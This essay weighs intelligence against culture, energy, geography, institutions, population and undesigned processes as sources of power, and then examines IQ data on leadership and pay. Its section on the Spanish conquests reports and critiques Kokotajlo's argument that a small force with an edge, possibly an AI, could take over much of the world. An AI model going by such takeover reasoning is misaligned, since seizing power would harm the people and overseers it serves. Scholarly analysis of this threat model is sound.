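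In his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich illustrates the idea with two imaginary populations. "Geniuses" invent a certain device once in ten lifetimes but have only one friend to learn from. "Butterflies" invent it once in a thousand lifetimes but have ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the device manages to learn it half the time. If *a* is the chance of inventing the device alone and *n* is the number of friends, the share *p* of people who end up with it settles where

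*p* = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*/2)^*n*

The last part of the formula is the chance that a person neither invents the device nor learns it from any friend. Henrich compares geniuses who have one friend with butterflies who have ten, but the formula also covers geniuses with ten friends and butterflies with one.

| Chance of inventing it alone | Friends | Share who end up with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.2% |
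| 1 in 10 | 1 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 99.9% |

Henrich concludes that people who want a society with good technology should prefer sociability to intelligence. The table supports this conclusion for one device that everybody can eventually have. Among people with one friend, being a hundred times more inventive raises the share who have the device about ninetyfold, but among people with ten friends it makes almost no difference, because nearly everyone has the device even without the extra inventiveness.

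However, the model leaves out any inventions after the first. If there are always more things to invent, a population of geniuses with ten friends each would make new discoveries a hundred times as often as the butterflies and spread them just as well. The better network would make their intelligence more valuable, because each discovery would reach everybody.

### Alice and Bob

Grace makes the case for culture with two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average 21st-century American who can get drinks from across the oceans, furniture and almost any information he wants. Grace accepts that much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, not Bob's own. Bob also has banks and instant messages to help him coordinate with others, whereas Alice might have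 had an occasional meeting of several tribes.

This is a persuasive argument against crediting Bob's comforts to his intelligence. But it compares a small difference in intelligence with an enormous difference in inherited knowledge, so it was likely to favour knowledge, and we can't infer from it what a very large difference in intelligence would do. Bob's advantage is also mostly power over things. He may have less influence over other people than Alice, who may have led her band.

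Grace adds that geniuses today live much like everybody else. Someone twice as intelligent gets a larger share of what society already offers, not technology that is twice as good. That is true of what geniuses can buy, but it understates the effect of their intelligence, because most of the benefit of an invention goes to other people. A chemist who finds a better fertilizer may live in an ordinary house and still change how millions of people eat.

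### Whether culture and intelligence are really rivals

Culture is a real alternative to individual intelligence as an explanation of why some people can do things that others can't. Franklin's men and the Netsilik probably differed little in native ability, and the Polar Inuit probably had about the same native ability before and after the epidemic. If "intelligence" means the ability of single minds, the historical claim therefore poorly explains differences between human groups.

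Yudkowsky could answer that culture is itself a product of intelligence, as he says of guns and money. Henrich reverses this, telling Harvard Magazine that the human brain tripled in size over the past two million years because people needed to acquire, store and organize what others knew. He also thinks cooking, a form of digestion outside the body, helps explain why humans have such small stomachs. *The origins of human cumulative culture* likewise treats advanced human cognition more as a consequence of selection for passing on culture than as culture's original cause. This is plausible but far from settled. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of explanations of human evolution, lists the cultural niche alongside rival hypotheses that stress hunting, long-distance running, open grassland or social scheming. If Henrich is right, culture and intelligence each made the other more useful,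 and neither came first.

A stronger reply in defense of intelligence is that other animals can live surrounded by human culture and acquire hardly any of it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never learned to speak, while Donald began to imitate her food barks. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, was probably the most accomplished ape raised around people. When he was about eight, he responded correctly to 72 percent of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did. Yet he never came close to using most of what the people around him knew, and apes who have learned human symbols have not started a tradition that later apes improved.

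So using human culture requires a human mind, and any explanation that leaves minds out is incomplete. But many parts of that mind could be the important one. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward and includes some obviously unnecessary steps. Children copy every step, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and get the reward more efficiently. But a habit of skipping steps that look pointless would be fatal when preparing manioc.

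Chimpanzees can learn some things from one another that they do not discover on their own. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if the animal held open a drawer and put a ball in it. None worked this out in three months, but after the researchers trained a demonstrator in each group, 14 others learned it. The study involved only one skill, and no chimpanzee improved it, but the result still suggests that the difference between apes and people is partly a matter of degree.

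In the largest direct comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following a pointing finger or recognizing what somebody was trying to do. The children and the chimpanzees both solved about 70 percent of the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children solved about 74 percent, while both species of ape solved only about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special abilities for learning from others, rather than simply more general intelligence than apes.

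The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they look. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) notes that the researchers deliberately chose an age at which children's physical skills roughly match those of chimpanzees. The apes also had to read the intentions of experimenters from another species. The study does show that children are far ahead in social learning before they are ahead in everything else. But human adults exceed chimpanzees at physical reasoning too, and by then they have spent years learning from others, so the results cannot show how much of the adult advantage comes from a better brain and how much from culture.

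## Energy, geography, institutions, armed force and other candidates

Culture consists largely of things that people thought of and passed on. The other candidates for most powerful force include coal, wild grasses, germs, property law, armies and population size. Depending on the candidate, intelligence may help produce it, multiply its effects or have little to do with it.

### Energy

The American anthropologist Leslie White thought energy drove history. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, quotes White's law from *The Science of Culture* (1949), which states that, if nothing else changes, a culture develops as each person harnesses more energy per year or as people's tools use that energy more efficiently. White called energy the "primary and basic" factor and tools merely the means of using it. *Culture and Energy Usage* describes White as the first social scientist to develop such a theory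 fully.

The theory is attractive because nobody can do anything without energy, and a shortage can stop an industry from growing. Smil (2004), in *World History and Energy*, gives the example of English iron. In the early 18th century a typical furnace made about 300 tons a year. Each ton of iron took 8 tons of charcoal, and each ton of charcoal took 5 tons of wood, so the furnace used 12,000 tons of wood a year, about what 2,000 hectares of managed woodland could regrow. The whole country made nearly 20,000 tons of iron a year and needed at least 1,100 square kilometres of trees. A million tons would have needed fifty times as much land, about a quarter of Great Britain. Britain made more than a million tons a year from the mid-1830s because ironmasters had switched to coke, a fuel made from coal.

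Preindustrial societies lived on recent sunlight in the form of crops, wood, wind and running water, while modern ones draw on fossil fuels, which took far longer to form than humans have existed (Smil, *Fossil-Fueled Civilization*, 2017). The most powerful Roman waterwheels delivered about 2 kilowatts, and the largest steam turbines deliver 1.5 million. People in the most developed parts of the West used roughly 4,000 kilocalories each per day near the end of the last ice age, 31,000 in Roman Italy and 38,000 in 1800, counting food, fuel, fodder and building materials. Americans used about 230,000 in 2000. The early figures are educated guesses, but nobody doubts that energy use per person rose.

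Smil nevertheless rejects the idea that energy determines history. The Mongols of the 13th century and the Muslim armies of the 7th conquered enormous territories without any new source of energy, and the Western Roman Empire declined without losing an existing one. Before it collapsed, the Soviet Union produced more oil and gas than any other country, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan became rich with hardly any fuel of their own. Smil concludes that energy limits what a society can do but does not explain what it chooses to do.

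Energy and intelligence are complements in the iron example. Coal had always lain under Britain, so its presence can't explain why ironmasters changed fuel when they did. Somebody had to work out how to make coke from it. But equally clever ironmasters in a country without coal would have had to import it or keep growing trees for charcoal.

### Geography and disease

Britain's coal was a geographical accident, and the American geographer Jared Diamond thinks such accidents explain much of history. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he asked why Europeans conquered the Americas rather than the Aztecs and Incas conquering Europe.

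His answer begins with farming, which produces the surplus that feeds smiths, scribes and soldiers. People domesticated 14 species of large plant-eating mammals before the 20th century. The ancestors of 13 of them, including the horse and the cow, lived in Eurasia or North Africa. The ancestor of the other, the llama, lived in the Americas. Crops also spread more easily across Eurasia because it extends from east to west, and places at the same latitude have the same day length and often a similar climate. A crop moving from Mexico to Peru had to cross the tropics.

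Diamond thinks that livestock also gave Eurasians many of their epidemic diseases, to which survivors became immune. He is probably wrong about smallpox, whose closest known relatives infect gerbils and camels. Either way, smallpox existed in Eurasia and not in the Americas. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, published in Discover, he argues that isolation was another disadvantage, which contributed to the different rates at which technology developed in Australia, the Americas and Eurasia.

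Diamond judges which animals could be domesticated already knowing which ones were. Wild cattle were large and dangerous too, and we know that people could tame them mainly because somebody did. He answers that Europeans later tried to domesticate zebras and failed. Humans may also have shaped some of the geography. Horses lived in North America until about 10,000 years ago, and hunters may have helped exterminate them, leaving later Americans without an animal they could have ridden.

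In Diamond's theory, differences in intelligence have nothing to do with who conquered whom. He even suspects that New Guineans are on average more intelligent than Europeans, though he bases this on personal impressions and a speculative argument about natural selection. Farming did require people who could understand plants and animals, but such people lived on every inhabited continent.

### Institutions

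Income per person in South Korea is about thirty times that in North Korea, according to estimates by South Korea's central bank. Geography cannot explain the gap. The two countries share a peninsula, a language and most of their history, and the North has more coal. There is also no reason to think Koreans on the two sides of the border differ in native intelligence. But they have lived under different governments and property rules since the 1940s.

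The Korean case is unusually clear. Elsewhere it is hard to tell whether good institutions make a country rich or rich countries can afford good institutions. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) tries to separate the two using the death rates of Europeans in the colonies. Where disease killed few Europeans, many settled and set up laws that protected their own property. Where it killed many, a few officials stayed to extract gold, crops or labour. These arrangements often outlasted colonial rule.

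If past death rates affect present income only through institutions, economists can use those rates to estimate how institutions affect income. They predict each country's institutions from the death rate alone and then check how income varies with the prediction. Present income can't have influenced deaths in the 19th century, so this removes reverse causation. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that each extra point on a ten-point scale of protection against expropriation multiplies income per person by about 2.6. In the working-paper version, they attributed about three-quarters of the income differences between former colonies to institutions.

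In another paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that former colonies that were relatively rich in 1500 are relatively poor now, and argued that they would have stayed rich if geography determined wealth. This is a good objection to the view that climate or soil permanently fixes a country's wealth, but a weaker one to Diamond, who mainly wants to explain why the colonizers came from Eurasia.

The death rates turned out to be a serious weakness. Albouy (2012), in a comment also called *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, points out that 36 of the 64 countries had no figure of their own and were assigned figures from elsewhere. The figure for Mali came from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49 percent of a French force in two months. Multiplying by six to get an annual rate produced 2,940 deaths per thousand soldiers, or almost three deaths per soldier. Some figures came from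 soldiers in barracks and others from soldiers on campaign, who typically died of disease at higher rates. Campaign figures were used more often for countries that are now poor. When Albouy removed the borrowed figures and allowed for these differences, the relationship between deaths and institutions almost disappeared. The confidence intervals for the effect of institutions on income were then often infinite, so the data could not rule out an effect of any size.

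Auer (2007), in another paper called *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, had already tried to settle the dispute by predicting death rates from a geographic model of disease. The model predicted the recorded rates, so they are probably not pure noise. But doubts persisted after Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, cites a colleague's report that many economists distrust the study, and adds that its data may fit other theories just as well as the right one. The figure of three-quarters is therefore unreliable, though Korea still shows that institutions can matter enormously.

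Institutions come partly from intelligence, since people think up constitutions and courts. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' account, local diseases determined which institutions each colony got. Institutions also affect what people can do with their intelligence, so a gifted engineer in Pyongyang cannot start a company.

### Organised power and shared beliefs

Smil's example of the Mongols suggests another candidate, organization. They numbered perhaps a million when they began their conquests, and they rode the same kind of horse as their ancestors. But Genghis Khan had united the tribes and reorganized their fighters into units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand.

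In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann built a theory of history on four sources of power (ideological, economic, military and political), each of which is a way of organizing people. A religion unites believers across borders, trade links producers and customers, an army concentrates violence, and a state regulates a territory from its centre. The Roman Empire controlled some 60 million people with about 300,000 soldiers, who also built the roads on which the state moved troops and traders moved goods.

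Mann uses the term "organizational outflanking" to explain how a few people can rule many. Suppose 20 guards control 1,000 prisoners, and a revolt would succeed if 200 prisoners joined it at the same moment. Even if every prisoner understands this, whoever moves first will die unless 199 others move too. The guards can share plans freely, but they prevent the prisoners from doing so. Making each prisoner more intelligent would help only if it gave them a way to communicate or to trust one another.

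This limits the effect of intelligence on power over people, although thinking also helps someone design an army or find a gap in the guards' routine. Mann does not rank any of his four sources permanently first. In his second volume he concluded that economic and military power dominated in the West in the 18th century, and economic and political power in the 19th. The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi objects that military power is a form of political power. Mann's theory is better at describing how power works in a particular century than at ranking its causes, and describing power rather than ranking its causes may be the right approach to the whole question.

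The historian Yuval Noah Harari ranks something close to Mann's ideological power first. In *Sapiens* (2014) he argues that a single human is not much stronger or more capable than a single chimpanzee, but that humans can cooperate in very large numbers because they believe in the same gods, nations, laws and money. Gossip and personal acquaintance can hold together a group of up to about 150 people, while hundreds of millions of strangers can use the same bank note as long as each expects the others to accept it.

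The anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived the figure of 150 by extrapolating from the brains and group sizes of other primates. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2021, one method gave a range from 4 to 520, so the threshold is very uncertain. A more serious problem is that every known society has shared beliefs, so having them can't explain why some societies conquered others. Harari suspects that a chance mutation changed how the human brain was wired and made shared fictions possible. If so, they depended on a change in cognition. But a belief can unite an army even if it is false and its believers are not especially clever.

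### Population

Larger populations can overwhelm smaller ones in war, but the economist Michael Kremer proposed a subtler advantage. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has a fixed chance of being lucky or smart enough to invent something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them all. He combined this with the assumption that, for most of history, population grew until the available technology could feed no more people. The model has two equations:

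growth rate of technology = *g* × *p*

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ *s*

- *p* is the number of people.
- *g* is how productive each person is as an inventor.
- *s* is the share of output due to land, which Kremer puts at one third at most.

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size. A world of 4 billion people should have a thousand times the growth rate of a world of 4 million. This growth is much faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant.

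This fits the record surprisingly well until recently. Around 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, and the population was growing by 0.0045 percent a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion, and it was growing by 2 percent a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. The pattern then broke down because people in rich countries have fewer children, which Kremer's extended model allows for.

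Fast growth and large populations could still have some other common cause, so Kremer looked for societies that could not borrow one another's ideas. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated several regions for thousands of years. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus renewed contact.

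| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | none | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World had ships and gunpowder, the Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australians had boomerangs and spear-throwers that Tasmanians lacked. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

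These odds count against coincidence but not against the other candidates. A larger landmass also has more wild species to domesticate and more varied climates, so Diamond's theory predicts much the same order. *More people, more ideas* also points out that population and technology feed back on each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the other.

The exact predictions are fragile too. To match the Old World's density, Kremer has to choose a value of *g* that gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the figure in the table. If *g* were 1 percent higher, his formula would give the Old World an infinite population before 1500. He acknowledges that the model is crude and sensitive to its starting conditions. The model supports the idea that population size matters but doesn't establish precisely how much.

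Intelligence is part of *g* in this model. Doubling everyone's inventiveness has the same effect on technology as doubling the number of people. Between 10,000 BC and 1990, population (*p*) rose more than 1,300-fold, while native ability presumably changed very little. Population therefore explains far more of the past acceleration than intelligence does. Kremer adds that *g* also depends on income and institutions, which helps explain why China and India long produced fewer inventions than expected for their populations.

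### Processes that nobody designed

Defenders of intelligence usually reply to all these candidates that materials and numbers are useless until a mind finds a use for them. Coal, for example, lay in the ground for 300 million years before anyone burned it in an engine, and wheat grew wild until people began to farm it.

Natural selection is a counterexample. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated how long an eye might take to evolve from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells. They changed its shape in steps of 1 percent, each of which let the animal see slightly more detail. After 1,829 steps they had an eye with a lens, like a fish's. The changes compound, so 1,829 of them multiply to a factor of about 80 million. They estimated that evolution would need fewer than 400,000 generations, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The calculation starts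 with cells that already detect light and assumes a supply of useful variations, but no step requires foresight, because selection works as long as animals with slightly better eyes leave more offspring.

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he imagined that a source of tin had disappeared. The price of tin rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to another metal, and hardly any of them need to know why. A planner who wanted the same result would have to know which of thousands of workshops could most easily do without tin. The people in the workshops have that knowledge, and some of them may not have thought about it until the price rose.

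Much of what looks like traders' intelligence in a market can come from the rules of the auction. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random offers, restricted only by a rule against trading at a loss. The programs achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Random prices can work because the total gain from a trade doesn't depend on its price. If a buyer values something at 10 and a seller can make it for 4, they gain 6 between them at any price from 4 to 10. The experiment was limited to a simple market with no new products.

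Processes such as natural selection and prices challenge the historical claim more deeply than coal or germs do. Coal is a resource that a mind can use, whereas these processes do some of the problem-solving that was supposed to require a mind. So when a defender of the claim points to a complicated and effective arrangement, such as London's food supply, we can't assume that somebody designed it.

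They can also defeat the intentions of intelligent people. Fishermen had caught cod off Newfoundland for centuries, and in the 20th century they became much better at finding them. Each crew had good reason to use sonar and larger nets, because otherwise other crews would take the fish. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, when the stock had fallen to about 1 percent of its earlier size. No crew had wanted the stock to collapse, and more skilful crews would only have made it collapse sooner.

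The best answer for defenders of intelligence is speed. Opticians took about three centuries to get from spectacles to the telescope, far less time than 400,000 generations. People can also study a process that nobody designed and then change it, as breeders did with natural selection and governments do when they set fishing quotas. This is strong evidence that intelligence can now do things that blind processes can't do in any useful time. But it doesn't make intelligence responsible for what those processes had already done, including building the brain.

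### The Spanish conquests

Most of these factors were at work when Spaniards overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large part of the world, and that a machine might do the same.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of about 200,000 people. The governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and took the city.

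Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother for the Inca throne. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed him and ruled through him for months before killing him. The Spaniards then governed through other Incas, mainly Manco Inca, who rebelled in 1536 but could not retake the capital.

Geography and population help explain why Spaniards sailed to Mexico rather than Aztecs to Spain. By Kremer's figures, nearly thirty times as many people lived in the Old World, where ideas could spread from one region to another, as in the Americas. Spain had acquired steel, horses, gunpowder and the compass largely from other parts of Eurasia. Smil attributes much of Europe's expansion to ships that combined two kinds of energy, wind caught by better sails and gunpowder fired from cannons. But energy use per person explains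 little of that expansion, since Western Europeans in 1500 probably used slightly less than Romans had fifteen centuries earlier.

Disease mattered in both conquests, though historians and amateurs argue about how much. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the force that came to arrest Cortés. It killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his accession, whereas most Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children. It also killed rulers in allied cities, and Cortés gained influence by confirming their successors. Kokotajlo underestimates these effects when he concludes that disease had fairly little to do with the victory. He argues that smallpox arrived after Cortés had entered the capital and seized the emperor, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that the final battle was still hard. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir,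 which led to the civil war.

Kokotajlo adds a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, to show that conquest was possible without disease. With about a thousand Portuguese soldiers at a time, Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, including Goa and Malacca, from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. But Kokotajlo exaggerates when he writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, because Albuquerque failed that year to capture Aden, which guarded the Red Sea. A navy also has its greatest advantage at ports. In most of Asia and Africa, Europeans held little more than coastal bases for the next two centuries, which suggests that disease did matter for conquering whole empires.

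Local allies are the factor popular accounts most often leave out. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. The Tlaxcalans, who provided many of the rest, had fought the Aztecs for decades and were pursuing their own war. The Aztec Empire was a network of cities that paid tribute but kept their own rulers, so a defeat at the centre encouraged them to change sides. In Mann's terms, Cortés could use armies that already existed instead of having to organize one of 100,000 himself.

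Central authority could also be a weakness. The institutions and shared beliefs that had made the Inca empire strong led many Incas to keep obeying Atahualpa after Pizarro had captured him, so one hostage gave the Spaniards control of a state they could never have built or even understood. Where no such state existed, Spaniards often failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. In southern Chile the Mapuche, who had no emperor to capture, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for three centuries. These cases contradict Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors did not have many failures, and they suggest that the victims' political organization mattered as much as anything the invaders brought.

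The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives most weight to disease, native disunity and steel. Steel swords were more useful than guns, which were few and slow to reload. Kokotajlo grants that weapons mattered but doubts they were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and thorough training would not have taken over Mexico. He credits the difference to the Spaniards' "strategic and diplomatic cunning", such as knowing when they could safely break a promise.

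Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' cunning to experience rather than intelligence. He argues that one small region could hardly have produced so many exceptionally talented commanders at one time. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. The Aztecs and Incas had never met people from another continent. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading several histories had not changed his overall opinion.

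The evidence for cunning also comes largely from the people who claimed to have it. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish authors infantilized the native population to justify the conquest. Cortés was writing to a king who might have had him executed for mutiny, so he had strong reason to present his luck as skill and his allies as followers.

There is no evidence that Spaniards differed from Aztecs or Incas in innate intelligence. If they did not, a difference in intelligence played no part in the Spanish conquests. Northcott's measure of a cause gives the same result, since replacing one side's intelligence with the other's would have changed nothing. Differences between individuals may still have mattered. Cortés was probably shrewder than Narváez, which could explain why Cortés, rather than Narváez, conquered Mexico, but the Aztecs and Incas had shrewd leaders too.

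A difference in intelligence might still have had an effect if there had been one. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give a machine the same benefits that experience gave the conquistadors. The conquests don't show that it would, since a clever newcomer without steel, immunity or Tlaxcalan allies might have died soon after landing.

But an advantage in intelligence might last longer than one in experience. By 1536 Manco Inca's soldiers had learned to fight cavalry in narrow valleys, where horses could not charge, and they destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Manco learned to ride a captured horse. The Incas could catch up because they learned as well as the Spaniards did. Against an opponent that learned much faster, they might have fallen further behind in the same four years.

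## Whether more intelligent people gain more power

Spaniards and Incas probably did not differ in innate intelligence, but individual people do, and armies, schools and employers have tested millions of them. If intelligence were the chief source of power, the most intelligent people should hold most of it, and Grace thinks they obviously don't. The large differences in power she sees do not seem to come from intelligence, and she says that Mensa, a society for people with IQs in the top 2 percent, "isn't a major force in the world". Money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also help people gain power, and she knows of no reason why intelligence should outweigh them all.

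Mensa is a poor test of whether more intelligent people gain more power, because people join it for company and puzzles. Studies of leadership, public office and pay are better tests, though none measures power directly. Leadership and office are the closest to power over people, while a higher income mostly gives someone more control over things.

### What a correlation of 0.27 means

Researchers usually describe the relationship with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A correlation of 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means a straight line doesn't help predict one thing from the other.

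Imperfect measurements make a correlation look weaker than it is. The same person scores differently on different days, and two employees may disagree about the same boss. Suppose an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.85 and leadership ratings have a reliability of 0.6, where reliability is the share of the variation that is not error. A true correlation of 0.27 would be measured as 0.27 × √(0.85 × 0.6), or about 0.19. Correcting for measurement error reverses this calculation. A second correction adjusts for range restriction. Companies rarely promote people with very low scores, so a sample of leaders has a narrower spread of intelligence than the population, which also lowers the correlation.

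Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples from 96 sources. The corrected correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, or 0.27 after also correcting for range restriction. It was higher in studies that used people's impressions of a leader's intelligence than in those that used written tests, perhaps because observers assume that successful leaders are clever. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, cite a correlation of only 0.17 from the same analysis between objective test scores and perceptions of leaders, such as how effective they are. By comparison, *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* cites correlations of around 0.6 between cognitive ability and how far people get in education.

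Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other explains. If intelligence and the other measure both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two random people ranks higher on that measure with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.

| Intelligence and | Correlation | Variance explained | More intelligent of two people ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
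| Perceived leadership, objective tests only | 0.17 | 3% | 55% |
| Leadership, with both corrections | 0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Education | 0.6 | 36% | 70% |

Intelligence is not much better than a coin toss at predicting which of two people is the better leader. It matters more at the extremes. With a correlation of 0.27, someone with an IQ of 130 has about a 3.2 percent chance of being among the top 1 percent of leaders, four times the chance of someone with an IQ of 100 (about 0.8 percent). But because so many more people are near the average, the top 1 percent of leaders would have a mean IQ of only about 111.

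### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

A straight line may be the wrong shape for this relationship. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can win over people who are less intelligent than the leader, but only if the gap is no more than about one standard deviation. Beyond that, they can't follow the leader's reasoning. Anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. On this theory, a leader's influence depends on the share of the group that understands the leader minus the share that could show the leader up:

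influence = [Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*x*)]

- *x* is how far the leader is above the group's average, in standard deviations.
- Φ(*x*) is the share of the group that scores below the leader.

For a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, which Simonton used, the formula gives these results.

| Leader's IQ | Understand the leader | Potential critics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
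| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

Influence is greatest where *x* equals 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. This assumes that people can follow a leader up to one standard deviation above them. That limit is a guess, but doubling it would move the peak only to 1.35. The group's average IQ matters much more, since a group with an average of 110 would do best with a leader whose IQ is about 129.

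The theory also assumes that leaders cannot successfully simplify what they say for their followers, because simple language might sound condescending to less intelligent people and naive to everyone else. If leaders could explain things simply without giving either impression, more intelligence would always help them, though each increase would help less than the last.

Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on 379 mid-level managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight people, including subordinates, colleagues and a superior, rated each manager anonymously. The researchers asked the companies, not the managers, to name the raters. Some of the managers also took a 12-minute intelligence test, averaging an IQ of about 111. Only 171 managers had complete data. After allowing for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, ratings of good leadership rose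 with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The theory had predicted a peak at about 124.

The evidence that leadership ratings rise with intelligence is stronger than the evidence that they fall at high levels of it. The managers' scores nearly followed a bell curve, which suggests that only about ten of the 171 had an IQ above 130. Ratings rose and then fell on eight of ten measures of good leadership, but measures of bad leadership did not show the expected opposite pattern. Allowing for a fall as well as a rise also explained only about 3 percent more of the variation in ratings.

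These ratings measured how managers seemed to others, which may differ from what they achieved. Antonakis and colleagues cite Simonton's research on American presidents, which found that more brilliant presidents tended to perform better in office but had won their elections by the narrowest margins. High intelligence may therefore help people more in exercising power than in getting it from voters.

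### Pay, wealth and office

Sweden, Finland and Norway tested most young men for military service, which lets researchers compare a man's score at about 18 with his pay decades later. The Swedish test covered verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic, according to CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) covers 59,000 Swedish men. Cognitive ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although Linköping University (2023) reports that they earned twice as much as the next 2 percent. Bol told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck probably plays a major role, as does the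 social environment someone is born into.

The plateau did not appear in neighbouring Finland or Norway. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) examined some 336,000 Finnish men aged 35 to 45, the same ages as in the Swedish data. Its graph looked much like the Swedish one for the lower nine tenths of earners, but above that, ability rose faster instead of levelling off. The Finnish data replaced each of the highest wages with a typical one for the top 1 percent, which would, if anything, have hidden such a rise. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found the same shape in Norway. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), adds that men with the lowest scores were almost absent among top earners, while some men with high scores earned very little. Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different.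 Since two larger datasets lack the plateau, it would be unwise to treat it as a general fact about intelligence and success.

The dispute about the shape also matters less than it seems. Finland's top 1 percent of earners scored on average at about the 80th percentile, close to one standard deviation above the mean, as in Sweden. The Finnish army sorts scores into nine bands, and 29 percent of these top earners were in the highest band. In theory that band holds 4 percent of men, though rising scores had increased its share. The highest-scoring men were therefore heavily overrepresented among top earners but were still a minority of them.

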